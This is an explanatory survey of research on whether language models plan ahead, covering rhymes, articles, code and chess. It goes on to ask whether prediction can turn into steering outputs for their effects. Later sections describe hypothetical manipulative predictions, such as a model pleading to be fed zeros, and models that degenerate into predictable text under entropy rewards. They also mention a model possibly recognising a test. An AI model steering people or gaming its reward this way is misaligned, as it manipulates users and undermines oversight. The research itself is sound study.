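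Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the last word and the words leading up to it. They could also make the model end the line with an unrelated word, such as "green", by inserting a representation of that word, even though it didn't rhyme.

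This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the edit to the later word changed the earlier words to fit the new one. "Like a starving" prepares for an animal, while "a powerful" doesn't. However, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study used few examples and one closed model, so outsiders can't repeat it. The method also requires a kind of transcoder that takes days to train on a powerful processor, even for a model of modest size.

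### Rhymes in open models

Maar and colleagues developed a simpler method and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Suppose we want a couplet whose first line ends in "sick" to rhyme with "pain" instead. They averaged a model's states over 85 lines that end in each sound, subtracted one average from the other, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's state at a single position near the end of the first line. (This technique is called activation steering, but it is unrelated to steering as defined earlier.)

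In most models, the edited lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended in the correct rhyme. The rest of the line often changed too. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers changed the rhyme to "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the middle of the second line prepares for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete what was left. The models no longer had any reason to rhyme, but all of them still produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The subject of the first line could explain some of this, because a line about a bird may lead to a second line about singing whether or not the poem rhymes. The edited lines are a better test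 because the subject of their first lines suited the old rhyme. Models completed these with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, occurring even in the smallest models they tested, which have a billion parameters. But the effect of their edits depended on position. Editing the state at the last word of the first line worked in every model. That state represents the word itself, including its sound, so the edit may have much the same effect as changing "brick" to "pain" in the prompt. The model could respond to the edited word without having chosen a rhyme in advance. The line break is a more informative position because it has no sound of its own, and edits there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

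*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two positions in three model families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyming word, and the probes did well at the line break in the largest model of each family. They then replaced the state at one position with the corresponding state from a couplet with a different rhyme.

In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a replacement at the line break produced the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of lines. This figure is based on only five pairs of prompts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the same replacement had almost no effect at any layer, although the probes had found the rhyme there. These models still used the last word of the first line.

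In Gemma 3, information about the rhyme moves to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this movement to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions. Copying through these heads alone produced the other rhyme in 57 per cent of lines. The model can use either the line break or the last word to rhyme. When Maar and colleagues stopped it from reading one of them, it still rhymed well, and it failed only when they blocked both.

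### Rhyming at the last moment

A model can rhyme without representing the rhyme at the line break if it looks back at the first line when the second is about to end. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces this mechanism in Qwen-3. Features that detect the approaching end of the second line make the model attend to the end of the first line and copy information about its sound, which raises the probability of words that rhyme. Activating these features near the start of the second line made all but the smallest model produce a rhyme more than two tokens early.

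The paper also reports that editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40 per cent of the time in larger models. Without any edit, these models rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The edit also changed the middle of the second line, but the new words didn't clearly prepare for the new rhyme. With the edit in place, the models were as likely to finish the original second line with the new rhyme as to finish the one they had written under the edit with it.

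This seems to contradict the result from removing the first line, which suggested that the middle words do prepare for the rhyme, including in Qwen3. But if the edit in this test is still pushing the model towards the new rhyme, the model may produce that rhyme after almost any words, which would hide a small benefit from the middle of the line. Together, the results suggest that the preparation is real but modest in these models.

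The smaller Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, appears not to have prepared its rhyme when it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" for the couplet about the carrot. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found no feature that both pointed to "habit" and changed the words before it. Some features represented the sound and others the idea of compulsion, as in "had to grab", but those that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word. The paper calls this improvisation. This one couplet doesn't show that the model never plans a rhyme, but it does show that a fitting rhyme isn't in itself evidence of planning.

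Even models that prepare for a rhyme may not choose a particular word in advance. Maar and colleagues tried to switch a line's ending between "light" and "night", which rhyme. Their edit changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 50 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may become more common in larger models, which would fit the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

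### A later word that changes the article

Choosing between "a" and "an" tests whether a model looks ahead over a much shorter distance, since the choice depends on the next word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an accountant". The correct article is "an" for 105 of them. Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Performance rose with size in the models above these, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

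The researchers looked for features at the word "is" that represented the coming noun. Removing these features made correct uses of "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". If a model writes "a" by default, it needs to anticipate the noun mainly when the right article is "an".

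The researchers tested the objection that a feature for "accountant" might directly favour the token "an", as if "an accountant" were one long word. Amplifying the feature had a much weaker effect when they froze all the others, so it seems to work partly through later features that promote the right article.

In another experiment, models completed sentences about how many animals were left after some had gone away, such as "Now there is 1 dog". Small models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They produced the right number when they reached it, but didn't use it to choose the verb before it.

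Maar and colleagues got a positive result even from models with a billion parameters. They used questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", and edited a state near the end of the question to favour the other noun. In all 23 models, the choice between "a" and "an" shifted in the right direction. However, they had kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and they measured a shift in frequency, whereas the Qwen-3 experiment measured how often the article was correct. Their result therefore doesn't mean that small models usually choose the right article for difficult nouns.

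In a smaller experiment, they asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 how many keys were left when 4 out of 7 were lost. After an edit at the question mark, the model wrote "is" in 93 per cent of its answers and "1" in 58 per cent. Writing "is" doesn't explain the wrong number by itself, because the model never wrote "1" when they put "is" in the prompt and made no edit. The edit must therefore have changed something about the number as well as the verb. This example was especially successful. Across all the test questions, such edits changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9 per cent of cases, and never from 1 to 3.

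### Planning in some programs and not in others

Many tokens in computer code make sense only because of what follows. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examines 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B had solved. The researchers suppressed features that pointed to a particular later token, then checked whether that token disappeared and the tokens before it changed.

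One problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. In the correct program, a comma is followed eight tokens later by a "1", which refers to the second element because programmers count from zero. When the model was about to write the comma, features associated with "1" were already active. When these features were suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, the "1" never appeared, and the program failed its test.

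The method found planning in 13 of the problems, improvisation in 11, and no clear answer in the other 36. Some edits turned the output into nonsense, and some of the supposed plans concerned a token that was already in the prompt, so the model may just have been attending to that token.

The definition may also count some features that aren't plans. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the earliest feature identified as planning for a "2" in the formula was in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. The type of number to find apparently came later in the prompt, so it is hard to see how a plan for the formula could already have existed. Suppressing the feature did change the formula, which shows that the feature affects a later token but doesn't establish what the feature represents.

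### Distance depends on the task

In ordinary text, readable information about later tokens seems to fade within a few words. Ma and Rui trained probes on passages from a large general collection and found that accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from token frequency. They predicted the rhyming word in couplets far better, even though it also came about eight tokens after the line break on average. The first line of a couplet gives much more information about how the second will end than ordinary text usually gives about one particular later word.

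*Internal Planning in Language Models* finds a similar contrast. It compresses a network's internal states into a small set of codes and measures how much information earlier codes carry about later decisions. On text generated by an artificial grammar, this information decays quickly. On path-finding tasks, where the first step depends on where the path leads, the early states keep substantial information about later steps.

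Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that models writing out long reasoning plan precisely only a short way ahead. They trained probes on the models' states to predict later tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. On problems that combine several steps, the probes could predict the answer reliably only near the end, once the model had written out the relevant computation. The probes' accuracy on later tokens fell quickly with distance, and they couldn't reliably predict how long the reasoning would be.

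Xu and colleagues found some early information about the final answer, which they describe as a rough impression from pattern-matching. It was less accurate than the answer a model gives without any reasoning, but it was still useful for identifying easy questions. When the early signal was strong enough, they skipped the reasoning. They could do this on 16.2 per cent of questions in one test of common sense and 12.4 per cent in a test of general knowledge, with very little loss of accuracy.

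The network may store a plan in a form that the probe can't read, so a probe's failure doesn't prove that there is no plan. But the result is what we would expect if the model uses the text it writes to work out the answer. If it could already calculate the answer internally, it would have less need to write out the steps.

The table sets these results side by side.

| Task | Distance | Strongest evidence |
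|---|---|---|
| Article before a noun | 1 or 2 tokens | Changing the noun's representation changes the article |
| Rhymed couplet | About 8 tokens | Changing the rhyme at the line break changes the line, in a few models |
| Short programs | Often several tokens | Suppressing a later token changes the code before it, in some programs |
| Ordinary text | Fewer than 8 tokens | Probes can predict later tokens |
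| Written reasoning | Up to the whole text | Probes find a rough early signal, but the precise answer only near the end |

Anticipation is easiest to find where the text so far narrows down a later token and that token affects an earlier one. For example, a description of an accountant's job makes the word "accountant" likely, which makes "an" a more likely article than "a". Where the later token is hard to work out, as in a long calculation, a network can't use it early even if it would help.

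### Several possibilities at once

Three of these studies found signs that a network represents more than one possible continuation. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that networks on the path-finding tasks kept information about correct paths that they didn't write.

The third case comes from the problem about tetrahedral numbers. The version of Gemma 2 without instruction tuning had features for two ways of continuing the formula, one with a "2" and one with a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct one.

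Search requires representing several possibilities, but a network can represent them without searching. Any good next-token predictor gives some probability to several tokens, and it may do the same for later words. "Rabbit" could be more active than "habit" because it is more common in poems about carrots. To show that the network searched, researchers would have to find that it generated ways a line might reach each word, evaluated them and used the evaluations to choose. They could then change the evaluation of one line and see whether the choice changed. None of these studies has done this.

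### Search and stored judgement in chess

Chess makes it easier to tell whether a good move came from a search, because we can calculate which moves are best and what should follow them. A conventional chess program finds a good move by trying out moves and replies. A neural network might do something similar, or it might have learned which move usually works in that type of position.

Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, they found representations of the best moves up to three plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. Leela normally combines the network with a separate search program, but these representations were inside the network itself. Ma and Rui count this as mechanistic evidence of learned lookahead. By itself, the finding shows that the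 network anticipates a sequence of moves, but not that it searches through alternatives, because representing the best continuation is not the same as comparing it with others.

Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without a search program around it. They trained a transformer on judgements of positions and moves that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had produced by searching. The transformer learned to play at a high level by estimating the value of each legal move and picking the best. It had learned to reproduce the results of Stockfish's search in new positions.

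This is the clearest example of how stored judgement can replace search. But we can't infer from it what the transformer computes internally, and given Jenner and colleagues' result, we can't assume the transformer never looks ahead.

Neither network learned by plain next-token prediction. Leela's network learns from games the program plays against itself, and its targets include the moves favoured by the search. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish's evaluations. Both kinds of training reward a network for capturing the results of lookahead, so these networks are evidence of what a transformer can learn to do, but not of what it would learn from ordinary text.

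### Base models and further training

The same caution applies to many of the language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further to be an assistant, so its rhyme planning may come partly from training that rewarded whole outputs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that reinforcement learning could increase the pressure to plan, because a model that writes its own text has to continue from its own mistakes, whereas under teacher forcing it always continues from the training text.

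The best way to separate the effects of next-token training from those of later training is to compare a finished model with its base model, which has had only next-token training. Maar and colleagues tested both versions of every model except the largest Qwen3. The instruction-tuned versions rhymed better and generally showed more evidence of planning, but the base versions showed it too. Edits at the line break worked in both versions of the two Gemma models where they worked well, so the representation of a rhyme at the line break doesn't depend on instruction tuning.

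On programming problems, the base version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 solved all 11 where the instruction-tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where it had planned. The comparison favours the instruction-tuned version, because the researchers selected problems it could solve, but the base model's failures were still concentrated in the planning problems. In some of these failures, the base model planned for the wrong token. In one, it prepared to find the largest digit instead of sorting the digits. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan and doesn't create the ability to plan.

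Base versions of Qwen-3 with at least 1.7 billion parameters were slightly better than the instruction-tuned versions at choosing "an", but much worse at choosing "is" before the number 1, even though they could do the subtraction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* attributes the difference to the training data, since the first task resembles ordinary text and the second involves mathematics, which instruction tuning emphasises.

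The path-finding experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the training objective, because they compare networks trained to predict one token at a time with networks trained to predict several. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports no consistent difference between the two in how much information the networks kept about later steps and alternative paths. Huang and colleagues found that multi-token prediction can greatly improve accuracy on some puzzles. But a network doesn't need it to represent where a path might lead.

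## Whether looking ahead turns into steering

A network that represents a later word can use it to predict the next one better, as some models do when predicting "a" or "an". A network that steers would instead select an output because of what it leads to, even if that made its current prediction worse. Byrnes raised this possibility in 2019, and the people who replied to him doubted that training would produce such a network.

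### Pyrite, hematite and a string of zeros

Byrnes's *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* is about interactive environments, in which a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. In the paper's solar cell example, the system knows from experience that its developers will train it on articles about whatever material it names, and that articles about pyrite will be confusing while those about hematite will be clear.

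The worry is strongest if the system predicts by picking the most coherent story as a whole, because each story includes the articles to come. "Hematite" followed by a sensible article is more coherent than "pyrite" followed by nonsense, so the system might answer "hematite" even if "pyrite" is the more likely word. It would then be choosing its answer partly for the answer's effects, although nobody gave it that goal.

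His second example is more extreme. The text so far is "Today, the EU passed a law". One possible continuation is about corn subsidies. In the other, the system writes that it is trapped in a computer and needs zeros as input, and someone gives it zeros. Suppose ordinary text has a log loss of 6 bits per token, while the plea adds 60 bits once and each zero after it adds 0.1 bits. From the eleventh token on, the continuation with the plea has the lower total loss.

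The commenter interstice answered the two examples differently. A system with consistent probabilities doesn't lower the probability of "pyrite", and interstice thought this consistency was easy to get, since even a simple recurrent network trained on sequences defines a probability distribution over them. If "pyrite" was easy to predict and the article was not, training changes the parameters that predicted the article badly and leaves those that produced "pyrite" unchanged.

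On the zeros, interstice argued that gradient descent only moves predictions towards the text the system observes. If the system gives the plea a probability of 10 per cent and the text always continues with something else, this adds 0.15 bits to its loss each time. The update lowers the probability of the plea, however easy the zeros would have been to predict.

Interstice accepted that training in an interactive environment might settle on strange predictions that come true because the system makes them. Suppose a bank fails with whatever probability the system publicly announces. An announcement of 60 per cent is then accurate, with an expected loss of 0.97 bits, and an announcement of 99 per cent is just as accurate, with an expected loss of 0.08 bits. A system that compared announcements by their expected loss would prefer 99 per cent. But gradient descent does not, on average, move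 the system away from 60 per cent, because the observed outcomes already match the forecast. Training therefore stops at a self-confirming prediction, even if another would make the outcome more predictable.

Byrnes accepted the pyrite argument and agreed that gradient descent doesn't reward manipulation as such. He argued that manipulation could still arise as a side effect of habits that training does reward, such as looking for patterns in all the available information and placing the next word in a longer context. A capable system with these habits might work out that its outputs affect its later inputs. It might then give a likely answer too low a probability, as in the pyrite example. He expected this error to steer the system mainly towards inputs it considers typical, and perhaps also towards unambiguous ones.

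This is a weaker claim than the original example suggests. Training corrects the error wherever it worsens predictions of the training text, so the error is most likely to survive in situations unlike that text. A system that has just discovered that its outputs affect its inputs could be in such a situation. The commenter who argued that looking ahead adds no information agreed that a system that reasons will sometimes be inconsistent, but was "not convinced that strategic behavior gets incentivised". The commenter thought this depends on the particular learning algorithm.

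### What fixed text rewards

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls training on fixed text consequence-blind. In such training, the best prediction doesn't depend on any effect of making it. A comment on that post gives an example where a model could make the second token easier to predict by steering the first toward 0. The second token is always 0 if the first is 0, but hard to predict if the first is 1.

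Suppose the first token is 0 in 30 per cent of texts, and the second token adds 3 bits of loss whenever the first is 1. The table compares a predictor that gives 0 its correct probability of 30 per cent with one that gives it 60 per cent.

| | 0 gets probability 0.3 | 0 gets probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first token, fixed text | 0.88 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Loss on the second token, fixed text | 2.10 bits | 2.10 bits |
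| Loss on the second token, if the model's own choice became the text | 2.10 bits | 1.20 bits |

On fixed text, the second predictor loses 0.27 bits. It gains only if the first token it chooses becomes part of the text it must then predict. Using earlier computation to prepare for later tokens is different, because it can lower the loss without changing the text.

A consequence-blind predictor should also ignore its own weaknesses. If a strong chess player would enter a difficult endgame, the model should predict that move, even if it would play the endgame badly if it generated the rest of the game. The post acknowledges that this can make the model's outputs poorly suited to its abilities, but argues that it probably makes the model easier to align with what people want.

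A predictor that ignores the consequences of its predictions can still produce text that steers people. People pursue goals, so a good model of human writing will predict words chosen for their effects. If a salesman in a story flatters a customer to make a sale, an accurate predictor gives the flattery a high probability. The post treats this as a separate problem, because the goal belongs to the character and the prediction can still be the most accurate one available.

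*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes blindness to consequences a formal requirement for a proposed system called Scientist AI. Its training may depend only on a fixed dataset and the system's prior assumptions. Developers may not reward it for the effects of its answers or choose between saved versions of it by measuring their errors after release. The system may still predict the effects of its own answers. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, as in the bank example, a separate program chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect.

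This is stricter than avoiding reinforcement learning, but it applies to one training run at a time. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record the consequences of released predictions and add them to the training data for a later run. Their proposal also differs from ordinary next-token training. The system would convert most text into statements that someone made a claim, and separately estimate whether the claim is true. They propose this partly because they expect a model that imitates human writing to pick up human drives.

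### When a learner can change its own data

Many predictions outside language modelling affect what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of such cases, gives the example of credit scoring, where customers change their finances to get a better score and the model stops working. Whether a learner exploits effects like these depends on how it learns.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built a simple test of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). At each step, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean 0. Its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step.

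Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 has an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that predicts just over 0.5 for the second number raises its loss on that number from 1 to about 1.25, but its loss on the first number falls to 0. This is a pure case of steering, because a worse prediction now makes a later one easier.

Ordinary gradient descent passed the test, as interstice's argument implies. Gradient descent often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 has easier targets later, so it does well and gets copied. This selection favours the behaviour even though no single gradient update does. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

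A second test showed that a learner can also fail without such an outer procedure. The learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. A learner that counts only the current reward should never cooperate, but one such method, a form of Q-learning, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its previous choice, so cooperation coincided with the higher rewards that earlier cooperation had produced, and the method credited those rewards to the current choice.

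Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited another, reduced the failures to near the normal level in both tests. This method didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where showing users an article changed their interests and their loyalty to the service. In that simulation, population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed the users more.

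These learners are tiny, and Krueger and colleagues designed the environments to reward steering. The results still show a gap in the argument from gradient descent. Developers also choose between training methods, datasets and saved versions of a model. Steering brings no advantage if they choose by loss on fixed text, but if they choose by each version's accuracy after people have used it, they may favour a version that makes its users more predictable.

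### Text written by earlier models

Developers now train language models partly on text written by earlier models. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) describe three ways a model's outputs could affect its later training, from least to most direct. Models' writing could enter the next training set through the web, developers could fine-tune new versions on users' conversations, or a model could learn continuously from its outputs and the responses to them. They draw on active inference, a theory in which brains reduce prediction error both by revising their expectations and by acting on the world. From this they predict that tighter feedback would lead language models to change the world to match the models' own predictions.

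The feedback alone doesn't give a model a reason to do this. When developers train a new model on an old model's text, that text is as fixed as any other, and the old model gets no lower loss for having made the new one's task easier. A commenter on the 2023 post questioned whether training on another model's text matters, since the two models are distinct. The post's concern is that a model may treat the correct prediction as correlated with its own behaviour, which makes it unclear what the model should predict. Another commenter compared this to predicting a clone of oneself, where consulting one's own thoughts may be easier than simulating the clone.

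Text from a model differs from human text in a relevant way. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points out that a model chooses each token to fit the text before it, and then writes the rest to fit that token. In one experiment, a model continued a human text for 32 tokens, after which the original human text resumed. When the model favoured its most likely tokens more strongly, its own passage became easier to predict, but the first human token after it became harder to predict. Even random tokens disrupted prediction of the human text less. Training on generated text therefore rewards a model for expecting predictable text, but a model can learn to expect it without steering towards anything.

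Repeated training of this kind mostly makes models worse. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compared models trained over several generations on generated text with matching models trained on real text. The first group fell steadily further behind at predicting real text. By the fifth generation, its log loss was higher by 0.75 nats for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and by 0.38 nats for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. This loss of accuracy on human writing is not evidence that the models steered their outputs to make later text easier to predict.

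### Rewards for whole outputs

Reinforcement learning directly removes consequence-blindness because it trains a model to choose tokens for their effects. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before it answers. A reader returned to the 2023 post to note that such a model can't be consequence-blind, because each token it writes becomes input for its later computation, and the reward depends on the result.

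Some researchers have rewarded models for writing text that the same models predict with high confidence. They hoped that more confident reasoning would also be more accurate, so that a model could improve without anyone supplying correct answers. As in the last row of the table above, the model's own choices become the text, and there is no penalty for departing from human writing.

Models rewarded for confidence in their predictions learned to make their text predictable. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that was rewarded for low entropy, meaning that it concentrated its probability on few tokens. After a few updates, it wrote the same character over and over whatever the prompt. *Two is better than one* (2026) used a related measure of confidence as the only reward, and the model's answers collapsed into templates of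 about 100 tokens.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports similar failures in programming. In the worst run with an entropy reward, accuracy peaked at 15.8 per cent, then fell to 8.3 per cent, while the outputs grew to about 8,000 tokens of almost perfectly predictable text. In other runs, a penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent the collapse.

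These outputs resemble Byrnes's string of zeros, but the models learned to produce them because training rewarded predictable text. They are good evidence that a language model can learn to make its own future output easy to predict when training rewards this. They don't show that a model trained on fixed text would try to do this.

### A trained system that departs from its objective

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists three ways a predictor might come to choose predictions for their effects, even if no gradient passes through those effects. It might have learned to search through possible predictions and compare their expected scores. It might generalise badly from purely historical training data when its predictions can influence the outcome. Or developers might have produced it by a method other than gradient descent.

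In the first case, the search would have to aim at a low score in general, including on future predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. On fixed text, however, a network that aims at long-term accuracy would make the same predictions as one that aims only at the next token. Both would get the same training loss, so the loss neither favours the dangerous aim nor removes it.

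Bengio and colleagues try to bound this risk. They divide possible predictors into groups with similar training loss and consider what share of each group is dangerous. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest of these shares before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase it. If the largest share were one in a million and training could raise it at most a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

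They argue that the share is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and that training does not directly favour predictors that make them. Both numbers are theoretical, and nobody has measured them for a large language model. The bound covers only harms that need such coordination. A single misplaced probability of the kind Byrnes described could count as steering without being dangerous in this sense.

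### Tests on language models

Byrnes ended his account of the problem by asking readers to find out by experiment whether it occurs in modern language models, and under what conditions. There are still few direct tests.

In 2022, two researchers tested four InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt told the model to choose between two answers with equal probability. One answer was offensive or false, the other was harmless, and each began with a neutral label such as "A" or "B". The researchers used over 1,000 prompts and measured only the probabilities of the two labels. Three of the four InstructGPT models leaned away from the offensive answer's label more than the original GPT-3 models did. When both answers were of the same kind, the InstructGPT models gave the two labels about equal probability.

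The models seemed to avoid a harmless label because of the words that would follow it. But both answers were already in the prompt, so a model could simply have connected "A" with the offensive words beside it. The researchers recognised this and began a second experiment to compare prompts where the label is a complete answer with prompts where the model has to write out the whole statement. If the models avoided the label more in the second case, that would be better evidence that the later words mattered.

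A commenter raised a deeper objection. Suppose the prompt introduces a conversation with an AI that never says anything offensive. The label of the offensive answer is then unlikely, so a model that only predicts the next token well will avoid it. A second model trained to imitate the first one without the prompt, or rewarded for inoffensive conversations, might behave in exactly the same way. The commenter thought the behaviour should be called short-sighted in all three cases or in none. The researchers thought training on whole outputs made a difference.

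The objection is correct that the behaviour looks the same. Detecting steering requires knowing what the accurate prediction would be, and no fixed collection of text supplies that prediction for a model that has learned to be inoffensive.

The researchers also considered a test for models with only next-token training that avoids this problem. Suppose "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training text, and one of those times it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long run of a's, which is very easy to predict. The accurate probability of the symbol is about 1 in 10,000, and a model that steers towards easy text would give it a higher probability. The researchers thought it would be hard to find such cases in an enormous training set. One could instead plant them in the training text of a smaller model, along with equally rare symbols followed by text that is hard to predict. If the model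 overestimated both kinds of symbol equally, it would just be bad at estimating the probability of rare tokens.

In 2023, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposed using Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma on language models. Researchers could explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. The post suggests fine-tuning the model in the game instead, with a reward that counts only the current step. If the model still cooperated with its future self, that would be fairly strong evidence, according to the post, that the system is malign.

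Imitation is a problem here too, since the training text describes many people who give something up now for a later benefit. A commenter called this a central obstacle to such tests. The author suggested making the tests very different from the training text, for instance by using an invented language. A capable model might also recognise the test, especially if the original paper was in its training data. The post is a proposal and reports no results.

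The closest evidence from 2026 concerns whether models react to their own writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token probabilities on various texts. Models with further training as assistants had entropy three to four times lower on text they were generating themselves than on other text. This was partly because chat replies are easier to predict than web pages, so the researchers also compared each model's replies with other models' replies to the same questions. Entropy was still 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own replies among models with around 70 billion parameters, but there was essentially no difference among models with around 2 billion.

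The assistants also settled on a topic before writing the first token of a reply to an open-ended question, while base models kept several topics open. When the researchers started the reply on a different topic, the assistant's entropy rose. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret these results as a shift from passive prediction towards acting. But low entropy could also come from familiarity, and the experiments don't test whether a model makes a worse choice now for a later benefit.

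In a comparison of successive training stages, OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, first treated its own text differently from other models' text after supervised fine-tuning, which uses fixed example replies. Reinforcement learning later widened the difference. A model can therefore come to treat its own text differently without any training on the consequences of its outputs.

The 2023 post reports many cases of larger models noticing that a language model was generating the text. Several readers doubted this and asked for a reproducible test. One relevant result is that the base version of OLMo-3 had essentially the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. We would expect this if next-token training gives a model no reason to treat its own outputs specially, but a model might recognise its own text without becoming more certain about what comes next.
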